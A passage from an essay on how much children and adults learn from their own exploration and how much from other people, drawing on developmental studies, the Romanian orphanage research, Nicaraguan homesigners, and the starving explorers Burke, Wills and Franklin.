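coins. If she sticks with the left lever, she will earn 0.5*N*. Trying the new lever is therefore worthwhile only if she has more than four pulls left. A child has most of her pulls left, and her parents cover the cost of the ones she wastes.

Gopnik thinks children also explore in their heads, by considering explanations that adults would dismiss. She calls this a "high-temperature" search, a term from a computing method called simulated annealing. A program using this method starts with a solution and repeatedly tries small changes to it. It always keeps a change that improves the solution. It keeps a change that makes the solution worse by an amount *d* with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. When *d* is 1, that probability is about 61% at a temperature of 2 and less than 1% at 0.2.

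A cold search improves quickly but can get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but much worse than a very different one. A hot search can escape such a solution but never settles on one. The usual remedy is to start hot and cool gradually, and Gopnik suggests that people do this as they grow up. She thinks this is especially useful in a species that copies so much, because adults tend to make only small changes to what they learned when they were young. For example, she still thinks of a computer as something with a keyboard, but her grandchildren assume that computers normally work by touch and voice.

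### Learning an unusual rule

Gopnik and her colleagues have tested this idea with a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks, called blickets, on it. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues compared children of about four and five with university students. Some participants saw single blocks set off the box. Others saw that it took a particular pair of blocks, neither of which worked alone.

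The experimenter then brought out three new blocks, D, E and F. Neither D nor E lit up the box alone, but D and F together did, and so did all three. Nobody saw F tried alone. If one block is enough, F must be the one that works, but if the box needs two, D probably matters as well.

When asked how to turn on the box, 21 of the 25 children who had seen the pair rule chose more than one block, while 18 of the 28 adults who had seen it chose only one. None of the 25 children who had seen the single-block rule chose more than one, so the children weren't just choosing extra blocks regardless of the rule. Gopnik reports the same pattern among low-income children and adults in Peru.

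She describes a similar result about people. If two characters both play on a trampoline and avoid a diving board, the trampoline is probably safe and the diving board probably isn't. Preschoolers explained the behavior this way, but six-year-olds, like adults, attributed it to the characters' personalities.

Children who had no training with the blicket detector usually assumed that one block was enough, so they started with much the same expectation as adults, but they gave it up more easily. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (2015) suggests two reasons. Children know less, so they have less to unlearn, and their minds may also be more flexible regardless of what they know. If the first reason is right, the adults had a problem much like the one Sutton sees in AI research, where people who start from human knowledge have trouble moving beyond it. But the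 adults presumably got their expectation partly from years of using switches and appliances themselves, so learning from experience can also make an expectation hard to give up.

### Paying to find out

Children risked nothing by exploring in the blicket experiments, but exploring in real life can hurt. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) designed a game in which players could lose rewards. It had 16 blocks with spots or stripes, in black or white. Three of the four kinds earned a sticker when placed on a machine (or, for adults, a star worth two cents). The fourth kind lost the player two stickers or stars. Players could skip any block, but then they learned nothing about it.

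A player who loses two stars on a white striped block may decide that all white blocks are bad. If she then avoids the white spotted ones, she will never find out that they are good. Psychologists call this a learning trap.

Liquin and Gopnik compared 64 children with 45 adults. All players started with four stickers or stars. During the first four turns, the researchers also asked them to guess whether each block was good. The table's middle column gives estimates from those turns.

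| Players | Good blocks tried | Chance of trying a block they expected to be bad | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–5 | 89% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Ages 6–7 | 77% | 29% | 10.53 |
| Adults | 70% | 6% | 11.16 |

Both groups of children were more likely than adults to learn the true rule, although the youngest earned the least. The children were more willing to lose stickers to find it out. They weren't just more hopeful, since they and the adults made similar guesses about the blocks.

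In another experiment, Liquin and Gopnik chose the blocks for the players. When choosing for themselves, young children had usually seen what happened with all four kinds of block, while adults had typically seen only three. When players were shown all four kinds, 59% of four- and five-year-olds and 43% of adults worked out the rule. When they were shown only three, 16% of the children and 6% of the adults did. Adults who saw the evidence that children usually gather therefore learned much as children did.

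This suggests that the children learned more in the original game because they collected better evidence. That evidence was also useful to the adults, who hadn't collected it themselves but watched videos online. Held and Hein's kittens had to do the moving themselves, but they were learning a skill, which is harder to pass on than a rule about blocks.

The children's advantage was narrow, though. They didn't reliably apply the rule to blocks of a new color, and they still put bad blocks on the machine more often than adults did, even after researchers told them the rule.

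*The elaboration of exploratory play* (Pelz and Kidd, 2020) suggests that exploration gets broader for much of childhood, which complicates the idea that people begin as broad explorers and narrow down. The researchers gave 105 children, from toddlers to 12-year-olds, a tablet game about cooking for monsters, with no points or goals. They measured how repetitive each child's play was by compressing the record of her touches, since a repetitive record shrinks to a smaller file. Older children repeated themselves less and discovered more items per touch. These results don't contradict Liquin and Gopnik, because Pelz and Kidd didn't test adults and their game had no penalty for exploring.

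More exploring doesn't always mean more learning. In *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* (Pope‐Caldwell, Felsche and colleagues, 2026), 325 people aged 4 to 81 looked for water in four jars on a screen. When each jar's yield stayed about the same, young children in Germany and in two communities in the Republic of the Congo switched jars more than adolescents and adults did. But young German children collected less water than older Germans. Few of the Congolese participants seemed to choose jars by how much water each jar had given before, so the game may not measure exploration equally well everywhere.

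### Children and reinforcement learning in 2022

Gopnik and her colleagues have also made a computer version of the blicket detector that both children and programs can use. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 four- and five-year-olds experiment with it for as long as they liked. The children typically set it off within half a minute, then kept testing it for several more minutes. They tested about 12 combinations on average, including repeats, while an ideal learner that considered only the single-block and pair rules would need about four. But the children were also testing other ideas. About two-thirds tried the same blocks in a different order, and some checked whether the machine would work with nothing on it.

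Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, gave a simplified version of the task to reinforcement learning programs. A program could test combinations of objects before taking a quiz on which ones were blickets, gaining or losing reward for its answers. After up to 120,000 rounds of training, the programs did well under rules they had practiced but poorly under rules they had not seen in training.

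The comparison was uneven because the children had spent four years handling objects and the programs had no prior experience. The researchers also acknowledge that there may have been too few rules to learn a general lesson from. The programs were small networks that trained in under three hours on one graphics card, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

A second experiment in the same paper tested learning from records of other programs' play. One learner scored 0.14 out of 3 after studying a trained program that tended to take the quiz too soon. It scored 2.37 after studying random play in which the player had to make 15 tests before the quiz. Like Liquin and Gopnik's adults, the learner did well when others had explored enough. But plain imitation learning did very badly, because the right action depended on which rule applied, and the program copied actions without working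 out the rule.

### Bending a hook

Children who explore this much might also invent simple tools. Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Making tools isn’t child’s play*, using a task that other researchers had used with crows. A small bucket holding a sticker sits at the bottom of a tall, clear tube, out of reach. The child has a straight pipe cleaner and can lift out the bucket by bending the end into a hook.

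Three- to five-year-olds consistently failed the hook-bending task. The table shows how often children have succeeded without help on this task and on another, in which they must pour water into a tube to float a peanut to the top. The rough figures for hook-bending come from *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, and the rest come from *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking* (Beck, Williams and colleagues, 2016).

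| Task | Children | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | Under 5 | About 5% |
| Hook | British, ages 5–7 | 48% (19 of 40) |
| Hook | Age 8 | About 50% |
| Hook | South African Bushman, ages 3–5 | 0 of 24 |
| Peanut | Age 4 | 9% |
| Peanut | Age 6 | 42% |
| Peanut | Age 8 | 58% |

The Bushman children get less direct instruction than Western children and have more need to make their own toys, but they did no better than children of the same age in an Australian city. In *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, 32% of 208 French and Serbian children made a working hook before anyone showed them how, and older children did better. According to *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge*, children's ability to invent tools keeps improving until age 16 or 17.

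Children find the task easy once they have seen someone make a hook. In the 2016 study, an experimenter bent a pipe cleaner in front of each child who had failed, and all of them then made a hook. In earlier experiments, some children saw an adult make a hook but not use it. They quickly made their own and worked out for themselves how to fish out the bucket with it.

The children who failed didn't lack any obvious knowledge. Even four-year-olds usually chose a ready-made hook over a straight pipe cleaner. Children still failed after bending pipe cleaners around a pen, which showed them that the material would hold its shape, and they did poorly even when the experimenter told them to make something. Success didn't depend on having lots of ideas either, since children who could name many uses for a brick or a blanket were no more likely to think of the hook.

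*The puzzling difficulty of tool innovation* (2014) reports that older children had trouble thinking of the parts of the solution but could combine them, while younger children couldn't combine the parts even when researchers supplied them. The University of Birmingham's *Paper explores children's tool innovation* describes experiments in which children who had used a ready-made hook were more likely to make one later.

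### Why rules are easier to find than tools

In the blicket task, three blocks make only seven combinations, and the box responds to each one immediately. Children can bend a pipe cleaner into any number of shapes, but almost none of them will lift the bucket. A slight bend works no better than none, so a child who is close to the solution has no way of knowing it.

A reinforcement learning program has the same difficulty when it almost never succeeds by chance. A demonstration solves this problem for a child by showing her something that works. This supports Patel's argument that imitation is a good starting point for learning from experience. *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task* gives the more familiar example of tying shoelaces, which a child is unlikely to learn without close observation or instruction, even if she has all the necessary finger skills.

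Gopnik accepts that children are worse than adults at making useful new tools. She argues that a toolmaker has to not only explore but also pick out the most promising idea and carry it through, which adults do better. Children can still be inventive in smaller ways. *Where innovations flourish* gives the example of two- and three-year-olds who don't know the words for turning something on and say "I can button it".

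The hook task probably underestimates what children could invent with more time. In the 2016 study, they had one minute before the experimenter showed them the answer, whereas a child at home might have all afternoon. But the task also makes invention look easier than it is. Adults usually solve it easily, but they have been using coat hooks and fishhooks for years. Even an eight-year-old who succeeds may be remembering a hook and working out how to make one, which is much easier than inventing a hook without ever having seen one.

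### Exploring what adults have arranged

Much of what children explore is also other people's work, so exploring it counts as social learning. Adults built the blicket detector, supplied the blocks, made up the word "blicket" and told the children there was something to find out. At home, a toddler opens cupboards that adults have filled and asks about things that adults have named.

Adults can also make a child's own experiments more informative. In the free-play study by Kosoy and colleagues, some children first saw one machine that needed a single block and another that needed two, while others saw demonstrations that left the possible rules unclear. In the first group, 71% collected enough evidence to identify the blickets on a new machine, compared with 32% in the second. The first group's demonstrations narrowed down what was worth testing, though children still had to find out which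 rule the new machine followed. In Bonawitz's study, by contrast, children explored less after a lesson that seemed complete.

The urge to explore doesn't depend on human culture, though, since young animals of many species have it too. Young hyenas explore a puzzle box in more ways than adults do. Young rats will approach a signal that warns of a shock, and are more likely to when their mother is there, while adults avoid it. Sutton could reasonably count this kind of exploration among the things people share with squirrels.

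Children, unlike young squirrels, grow up in houses full of tools. A four-year-old who can't invent a hook may hang her coat on one every day, and that may be how she knows to choose the hook when a researcher offers her one.

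## Children raised without normal care or without a language

To learn how much of a child's ability comes from other people, researchers study children who, because of abuse, neglect or deafness, missed some of what other people normally provide. They cannot raise children in isolation, as biologists have done with finches. Most of the children they study missed several things at once.

### Victor and Genie

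In 1800, people in southern France captured a boy who seemed to have lived alone in the woods for several years. A physician, Jean Marc Gaspard Itard, named him Victor and spent five years trying to teach him. Victor learned to understand some of what people said, to recognize simple written words and to help around the house, but he never learned to talk.

Genie is the pseudonym of an American girl born in 1957. From the time she was about 20 months old, her father kept her in a locked room, usually strapped to a child's toilet or bound in a crib, and forbade anyone to interact with her. When the authorities found her at 13, she had no language. Over the next few years she learned many words and combined them well enough to say what she wanted, but she never mastered English grammar.

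The cases of Genie and Victor don't establish that a child who misses out on language early can never fully learn it, because their difficulties may have had other causes. Genie was also severely malnourished and abused. Her father believed that she was intellectually disabled before he locked her up, and the scientists who later studied her disagreed about whether he was right. Nobody knows how Victor came to be in the woods. If his parents abandoned him because he didn't speak, then isolation didn't cause his silence.

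Other stories of wild children are even less reliable. The French surgeon Serge Aroles spent four years searching archives for every case reported between 1304 and 1954 and accepted only one, that of Marie-Angélique Memmie Le Blanc. She lived wild in French forests from the age of 9 to 19, and learned to read and write as an adult. She had spent her first nine years among people, though, so we can learn little from her case about a child who has had no upbringing.

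### A trial of foster care in Bucharest

Romania kept tens of thousands of children in institutions under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu and for years after his fall. Comparing children who stayed in institutions with those who moved to families can be misleading, because families may pick the healthier children. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by choosing at random which children were placed with families.

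The researchers screened 187 young children in Bucharest's six institutions for abandoned children and excluded 51 for medical reasons. They assigned the other 136 to two groups at random by drawing numbered slips of paper from a hat (Nelson, 2007). Half went to foster families, at an average age of 21 months, and the rest stayed in "care as usual", which at first meant the institution. The city had almost no foster care at the time, so the researchers recruited and paid the foster families themselves.

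The table shows average scores on tests of development or IQ, where 100 is typical. The age-18 scores come from *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, by Humphreys, King and colleagues. The last column is for local children who had always lived with their families.

| Age at test | Care as usual | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
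| 3½ | 77.1 | 85.7 | 103.4 |
| 4½ | 73.3 | 81.0 | 109.3 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 94.8 |

The tests differed from age to age, so the falling scores don't mean that the children were becoming less able. At every age, the foster care group scored about eight or nine points higher than the group in care as usual. Because the researchers assigned children to the groups at random, foster care very probably caused the difference. The true benefit of family life may be larger, because the Romanian authorities remained free to move children and the researchers kept counting those who moved in their original group. By age 4½, only 20 of the 68 children in the care-as-usual group were still in institutions.

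The gap between the fostered children and those who had never lived in an institution is harder to interpret because abandonment was not randomly assigned. The abandoned children weighed about 570 grams less at birth, so some of their difficulties may have begun before they entered an institution.

Children who moved earlier generally did better:

| Age at move to foster care | Score at 3½ | Score at 4½ |
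|---|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 94.4 | 84.8 |
| 18–24 months | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| 24–30 months | 80.1 | 78.1 |
| Over 30 months | 79.7 | 71.5 |

The differences at 4½ could be due to chance, partly because only eight children in the oldest group took the test. The children who moved early had also spent longer with their foster families by the time of each test. Nelson and his colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing children after 16 to 18 months of foster care. Those placed before 18 months averaged 89.6 and the rest 83.1, a difference that could also be due to chance. At age 18, Humphreys and colleagues found that each month's delay went with an IQ about 0.8 points lower, a result of borderline statistical significance. All the children had moved by the age of 33 months, so the trial can't show whether moving becomes too late at some age.

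The trial's benefits extend to everyday skills such as communication and self-care. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an analysis in which the foster care group, at nearly 19, had the practical skills of a typical 15-year-old, while the care-as-usual group had those of a typical 12-year-old. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, a follow-up on physical health at an average age of 22.6, reports that the foster care group had gained more weight than the care-as-usual group.

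### Romanian children in British families

The English and Romanian Adoptees study follows 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania in the early 1990s. According to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, the children had entered institutions very early, and virtually none left until the regime fell in 1989. How long a child stayed therefore depended mostly on when she was born rather than on whether she seemed bright, so the study has some of the advantages of a randomized trial.

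*Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) compared these children with 52 adopted within the UK. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution had about as few problems as the British adoptees at most ages. Those who had stayed longer, up to 43 months, were much more likely to have an IQ below 80 at ages 6 and 11, but by their early twenties they were no more likely than the British adoptees to score that low.

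Their other problems lasted into adulthood, when they still had more symptoms of autism, had more trouble paying attention and were less reserved with strangers. Among those who had spent more than six months in an institution, 36% were unemployed, compared with 14% of the British adoptees. But 15 of them, about a fifth, had no significant problems at any age.

Their intellectual recovery was also incomplete. For *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 British adoptees. On average, the Romanians' IQs were about 11 points lower and their brains were 8.6% smaller. Each extra month in an institution was associated with a 0.27% smaller brain. Neither birth weight nor weight on arrival in Britain explained this.

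The adoptees still did much better than the fostered children in Bucharest, whose average IQ at 18 was below 75. The adoptees had left institutions earlier, after about a year on average, and joined mostly prosperous, stable families, whereas more than half of the Bucharest children had left their original foster families by their late teens. By age 11, 45% of the adoptees had also received special educational support (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026, *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*).

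### What the children went without

The institutions deprived children of much more than teaching and people to copy, so these studies are not good evidence for Patel. Mackes and colleagues describe children who often had too little food, hardly any toys and minimal contact with anyone, and who spent their days in cots. A child in a cot can't wander around like the babies in Adolph's study, open a cupboard, or go after a spoon she has dropped. She loses the experience that Sutton thinks intelligence comes from, along with nearly everything else, so he would expect her to do badly too.

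In the Bucharest tests, young adults who had lived in institutions scored 24 points lower on verbal comprehension and 22 points lower on perceptual reasoning than those who had not. If they had mainly missed out on what adults teach, their vocabulary and general knowledge should have suffered much more than their ability to solve visual puzzles. Foster care seemed to help more with verbal comprehension (11 points) than with perceptual reasoning (6 points), but these estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference.

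Affection may matter as much as either kind of learning. Humphreys and colleagues had ratings of the care each child received early in life and of the child's attachment security, which is roughly whether she used her caregiver as a safe base. In their statistical models, quality of care accounted for 49% of foster care's effect on IQ, and attachment security for 71%. The percentages overlap because good care helps make a child secure. Better food and schools could also have contributed.

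### Deaf children who invent their own signs

A deaf child in a hearing family can have enough food, affection and freedom to explore, but no language she can learn. This happens when she can't hear speech and nobody around her knows a sign language. Such children communicate with gestures they make up, called homesign, and some use it all their lives.

Young homesigners point a great deal, according to *Creating a communication system from scratch*, and they act out what they can't point to. Their gestures also have some grammar. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* follows a Nicaraguan boy, Julio, from age 7 to 12. As he got older, he developed systematic contrasts in his handshapes, for example to distinguish someone moving an object from the object moving by itself. His family couldn't have taught him this as part of a language, because none of them signed. Apart from his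 grandmother, they didn't engage with him much. The comparison with orphans is therefore imperfect, because not every homesigner has a rich social life.

Homesign lacks much of what a full language has. To describe a ball rolling down a hill, English speakers use one word for how it moves ("rolls") and another for where it goes ("down"), and signers of established languages can do much the same. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* describes Turkish homesigners who usually didn't separate the two. They showed both in a single movement for about half of such events, and showed only the path for another 35%.

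Patel wrote that nobody invents their own language. Homesigners come closer to doing so than he allowed, and they have no model to copy. But they do have people to communicate with, and they learn from those people's reactions which gestures work.

### How Nicaraguan Sign Language grew

Deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other before the 1970s. A school in Managua began with 25 deaf pupils in 1974 and, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, had 251 by 1983. The teachers concentrated on lip-reading Spanish. But the children signed to each other on the playground and the school bus, as *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* recounts, and their separate homesigns gradually merged into a shared language. Younger children then learned it from older ones.

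Researchers divide the signers into cohorts by when they joined, so they can compare stages of the language while its creators are still alive. In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek asked signers to retell a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a street. Hearing Nicaraguans, gesturing as they spoke, showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, and so did many first-cohort signers. Later cohorts more often made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs resemble the event less, but signers can reuse each one in other sentences.

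Later signers also have better ways to keep track of characters. If a storyteller acts out walking and then eating, the audience can't tell whether one man did both. A signer can make this clear by naming each man, or by giving each man a place in front of her and shifting towards it. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* traces a move from naming to using space.

*From Seed to System* (Kocab, Senghas and Pyers, 2022) compared the face and body movements that go with questions in 34 Nicaraguan signers from three cohorts and 16 hearing people who didn't sign. Hearing Nicaraguans make such movements as gestures, and successive cohorts of signers turned them into a more regular part of their language's grammar.

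First-cohort signers have used the language longest, but in these respects their version is the simplest, so practice alone was not enough to enrich it. It became richer when young children learned it from older ones. The later cohorts also joined a larger community and were exposed to signing from a younger age than the founders, so it isn't clear how much each of these factors contributed.

Children who learn this way end up with regularities that the people they learned from lacked, so they aren't just imitating. They also aren't each starting from their own experience, because Julio had years of that and did not get nearly as far.

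### Counting without number words

Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) describe two number systems that people share with babies and other animals. One keeps exact track of up to three objects, and the other estimates larger numbers. Many researchers think that people need number words to keep exact track of larger numbers, such as seven (Carrigan, Coppola and Shusterman, 2022).

Much of the evidence about language and number used to come from the Pirahã and Mundurukú, Amazonian peoples whose languages have no exact words for larger numbers. They have trouble matching large sets, but they may also have little need for exact numbers. Homesigners in Nicaragua live among people who count all the time, so Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four of them, aged 20 to 29, in *Number without a language model*. The four had jobs and hearing friends and handled money well. Three of them did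 better than chance on every money task, which included judging whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more than a 100-unit bill.

When money wasn't involved, they were accurate only with small numbers. One of them, retelling a story about ten sheep, held up nine fingers. The researchers compared them with four hearing Nicaraguans who had never attended school regularly and two deaf users of American Sign Language. Everyone did well with up to three objects, and the table shows how often they were exactly right with more.

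| Task | Homesigners | Hearing, unschooled | Deaf signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many, after a glimpse | 31% | 34% | 50% |
| Match a set, with a chance to count | 33% | 91% | 94% |

After only a glimpse, the hearing Nicaraguans were hardly better than the homesigners. Their advantage came from counting.

The homesigners understood that a set has an exact number. An experimenter put some objects in a box and held up that many fingers. When she only stirred the objects, the homesigners gave the same number back 97% of the time, and when she removed one or doubled them, they never did. They had even invented part of a method, sometimes matching fingers to the objects they could see. But none of them used their fingers to keep count when she knocked on their fists several times and asked for the same number of knocks back.

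Four people is a small sample. Spaepen and colleagues suggest that tally marks, written numerals or an abacus might work in place of number words, though other people invented these too.

Watching other people may not be enough to understand their minds either. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that adult homesigners with fairly normal social lives did not understand that people can have false beliefs. Most five-year-olds know, for example, that if a woman hides her keys in a drawer and someone moves them while she is out, she will still look in the drawer.

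### Why there is no percentage

A person without a language can still estimate quantities, earn a living and invent gestures with some grammar. This supports Sutton's view that a good deal of intelligence doesn't depend on language. His case would be stronger if the homesigners hadn't been able to learn by watching others work and using their tools and money. The Nicaraguan children needed each other to create a shared language. Some of its grammar appeared only after younger children had learned from older ones, though this took years rather than centuries.

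No one can use this evidence to assign a percentage to each kind of learning. Suppose a child's skill equals what she gets from her own practice multiplied by what she gets from other people. If both are 10, the skill is 100. Removing either one brings it to zero, so the whole skill could be credited to either. Real skills aren't so simple, but a child does get more out of handling coins if she has learned to count, and more out of a counting lesson if she has handled coins.

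IQ scores can't give the percentage either. They rank people against others of the same age, so a score of 65 doesn't mean that someone has 65% of the usual ability. And no one has measured the IQ of a person who learned nothing from others, because a baby left entirely alone would die.

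## Explorers who starved where local people lived well

Unlike a neglected child, a stranded explorer has had a normal upbringing, speaks a language, and badly wants to stay alive. But he doesn't know what local people know about living where he is stranded. On several nineteenth-century expeditions, explorers starved in places where local people were raising families.

### Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

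Nineteen men left Melbourne in August 1860 to cross Australia to the Gulf of Carpentaria, on the north coast, and return. Robert O'Hara Burke led them, and William John Wills was the surveyor. Only four of the original party reached the Gulf, according to the National Library of Australia's *Inland adventures*, and one of those died on the way back. On 21 April 1861, Burke, Wills and John King got back to their depot on Cooper Creek, in the desert interior, and found that the men waiting for them had left that day.

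The three dug up food the others had buried for them and tried to reach a settlement in South Australia, but lack of water forced them back to the creek. Their last two camels died. The Yandruwandha, the Aboriginal people who lived there, ate fish and cakes made from nardoo, a small fern with leaves like clover. When the plant dies, it leaves hard spore cases about the size of a split pea on the dry mud, and people pounded these into flour. In his chapter on the expedition in *The Yarli Project 2* (Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association, 2023), the anthropologist Philip Clarke describes nardoo as a food for hard times, because it was still plentiful in a drought.

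Wills wrote in his journal that on 7 May the Yandruwandha brought him and Burke so much fish and nardoo that the two men couldn't finish it. The explorers wanted to make nardoo cakes themselves, but according to *John King's Narrative*, they couldn't explain that they wanted someone to show them how to find the seed. Wills went out looking for a nardoo tree. Burke and King twice set off to learn more from the Yandruwandha, who had moved camp. On 17 May, King noticed a plant that he took for clover, then saw the nardoo seeds.

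At first the men boiled the seeds because they had no way to pound them. Then they found a pounding stone in an empty shelter, but pounding was so slow that they had to mix the nardoo with their remaining flour. By 20 June they had nothing but nardoo, and were eating four to five pounds of it a day between them. That much wheat flour would have given each man more than 2,000 calories. Wills, who by then could hardly stand, wrote, "I cannot understand this nardoo at all".

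The explorers were no better at fishing. Local people on Cooper Creek stretched fine nets across the waterholes at night. Wills had traded some fishhooks for a meal, and he found two fish himself, one that crows were already eating and one that was choking on another fish.

Burke made things worse. When a group of Yandruwandha came one night with nets of cooked fish, he knocked the nets out of their hands and told King to fire his gun. King explained that Burke was afraid they would always be at the camp if he was too friendly. But the Yandruwandha also grew tired of their guests, and made signs to Wills that he should leave. At the end of June, Burke and King left Wills with some food and went to look for the Yandruwandha. Burke died within a few days, and King went back and found that Wills had died too.

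King then followed the Yandruwandha's footprints, and they took him in. When they tried to send him away, he pretended not to understand and went with them to their next camp. He shot crows and hawks for them. After he treated a woman's sore arm, she and her husband gave him nardoo every night and morning. A relief party found him on 15 September. He survived mainly because other people fed him, so his case doesn't show how quickly a newcomer can learn to find and prepare the food himself.

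### What was wrong with the nardoo

Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that breaks down thiamine (vitamin B1). The body needs thiamine to get energy from food, and people who go without it develop beriberi, a disease that damages the nerves and heart and weakens the legs. Animal Health Australia (2019) cites a finding that nardoo has 100 times as much thiaminase activity as young bracken, a fern that can poison livestock. Freshwater mussels contain the enzyme too, and Wills ate some in May.

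Writers about the expedition disagree more about how much beriberi contributed to the men's deaths than about whether they had it. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* attributes the deaths to malnutrition, which beriberi made worse. Welch, who had been on the relief expedition, gives an older explanation in *The Tragedy of Cooper's Creek*, that nardoo is hard to digest and has little nourishment in it.

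The best evidence for beriberi is that all three men became weak in the legs, and that King had lasting nerve damage, which Clarke attributes to a long lack of thiamine. But Wills had already complained of a "leg-tied feeling" in April, before he was living on nardoo. In his last entry he recorded a pulse of 48 and limbs that were "nearly skin and bone", which are typical signs of starvation. The men were also cold and had hardly any clothes left.

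It is also unclear what protected the Yandruwandha. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* gives the usual explanation, that nardoo is poisonous unless soaked. But according to Rathie, in *Mysteries of Nardoo*, the enzyme resists heat, and local people presumably stayed well because they ate many other things. Baking can't have been essential, since one of Wills's hosts served him a bowl of raw nardoo flour mixed with water, which seemed to be a delicacy. *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*, from the botanic gardens society Friends of the ANBG, combines the two explanations, with processing removing part of the danger and a varied diet offsetting the rest.

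The explorers needed local knowledge whether the problem was the processing or the diet. If it was the processing, they had left out a step whose purpose nobody could see, and this would be a good example of why people should copy a recipe exactly. If it was the diet, they mainly lacked nets and knowledge of other foods.

Two other members of the expedition did better on nardoo. Myles Lyons and Alexander McPherson got lost while carrying messages to Burke in late 1860. Their Aboriginal tracker, Dick, left them with local people and went for help. When he returned with a doctor, the two had lived for weeks on a little nardoo flour a day. Lyons was baking cakes, and McPherson seemed to be out gathering more nardoo. Their ordeal was shorter and they hadn't just crossed a continent, but they also had Dick to speak to local people for them.

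### What Franklin's crew did not know

Sir John Franklin left Britain in 1845 with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the top of North America. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) calls his expedition the best-equipped in the history of British polar exploration. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the crew tried to walk out. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, though lead from their food tins may have contributed. Inuit, whose name for the island's main harbor means "lots of fat", had been raising children in the region for at least 700 years, as Boyd points out in *Culture*.

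The Netsilik, the Inuit who live there, hunted seals in winter much as Patel described. Seals keep breathing holes open in the ice, and hunters chose holes under snow, which muffled their footsteps. A hunter opened the hole, smelled it to check that a seal still used it, and felt inside with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. He then covered most of the hole with snow, fixed a bit of down over the gap, and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. When he struck, the head of his harpoon came off in the seal, tied to a strong line that he held until the animal tired.

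He needed the right clothes to wait that long. The best were made from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. To keep water out, women sewed the boots with a double stitch, using needles that made holes narrower than the thread. The family lived in a snow house that could reach 10 to 20°C inside. There was no wood to burn, so they melted sea ice for drinking water over lamps that burned seal fat. Hunting, sewing and keeping a lamp depended on one another, so a sailor who mastered only one would soon have died.

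The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He made a point of getting to know the Netsilik, who taught him to make clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dog sleds. He then completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

### The cultural niche

Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Netsilik and had every reason to learn how to live where the Netsilik did, but they failed to do so in two years. Boyd and colleagues call cases like this "the lost European explorer experiment" and use them to argue against the psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who think people can live almost anywhere because they can reason about cause and effect and improvise solutions to new problems. On that view, learning from others mainly saves effort. Boyd and colleagues conclude instead that humans occupy a "cultural niche", in which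 each group inherits tools and knowledge that have built up over generations, that none of its members could have invented alone, and that they often can't explain.

Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success*, a 2016 lecture with the same title as his book, puts the general thesis in four words: "It's not our intelligence." People learn from those who seem skilled, successful, healthy or prestigious, he argues, and over many generations this brings good practices together without anyone designing the result. He thinks it also changed human biology, because once survival depended on inherited skills, natural selection favored brains that were better at acquiring them. (Heyes, as we have seen, thinks culture itself produced more of this psychology.)

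Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a starchy root that contains cyanide, suggests that experience could mislead even a person with plenty of time. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, explain that thorough leaching and toasting make the root edible, but that cyanide does serious harm in the long run even in amounts too small to taste.

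A cook who skips some of this work saves time, and her family enjoys the meal. If skipping it raised each person's risk of a chronic illness from 1% to 3% a year, a family of six could expect 0.9 cases over five years instead of 0.3. They could easily see no illness either way, and if somebody did fall ill, they would have no evidence that the manioc was the cause.

In Silver and Sutton's example of a reward from the environment, somebody eats a cake and reports that it is tasty. People could say the same of manioc bread every day for years while it slowly poisoned them. Health would be a better reward, but the effects appear too late, and health varies for too many other reasons, for one cook to learn much from it. Wills had a similar problem over a few weeks. He suspected the nardoo and decided on 15 June to eat less of it, but soon had nothing else to eat. On 27 June, two days before his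 last journal entry, he thought the nardoo was beginning to agree with him.

### How good a test it was

Boyd and colleagues give striking examples of failure, but they don't count how many stranded people failed and how many coped. In *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, the philosopher Houkes (2012) calls such stories "motivational narratives". He points out that they don't match Henrich's own mathematical model of how small populations lose skills. That model puts no upper limit on what an individual might invent.

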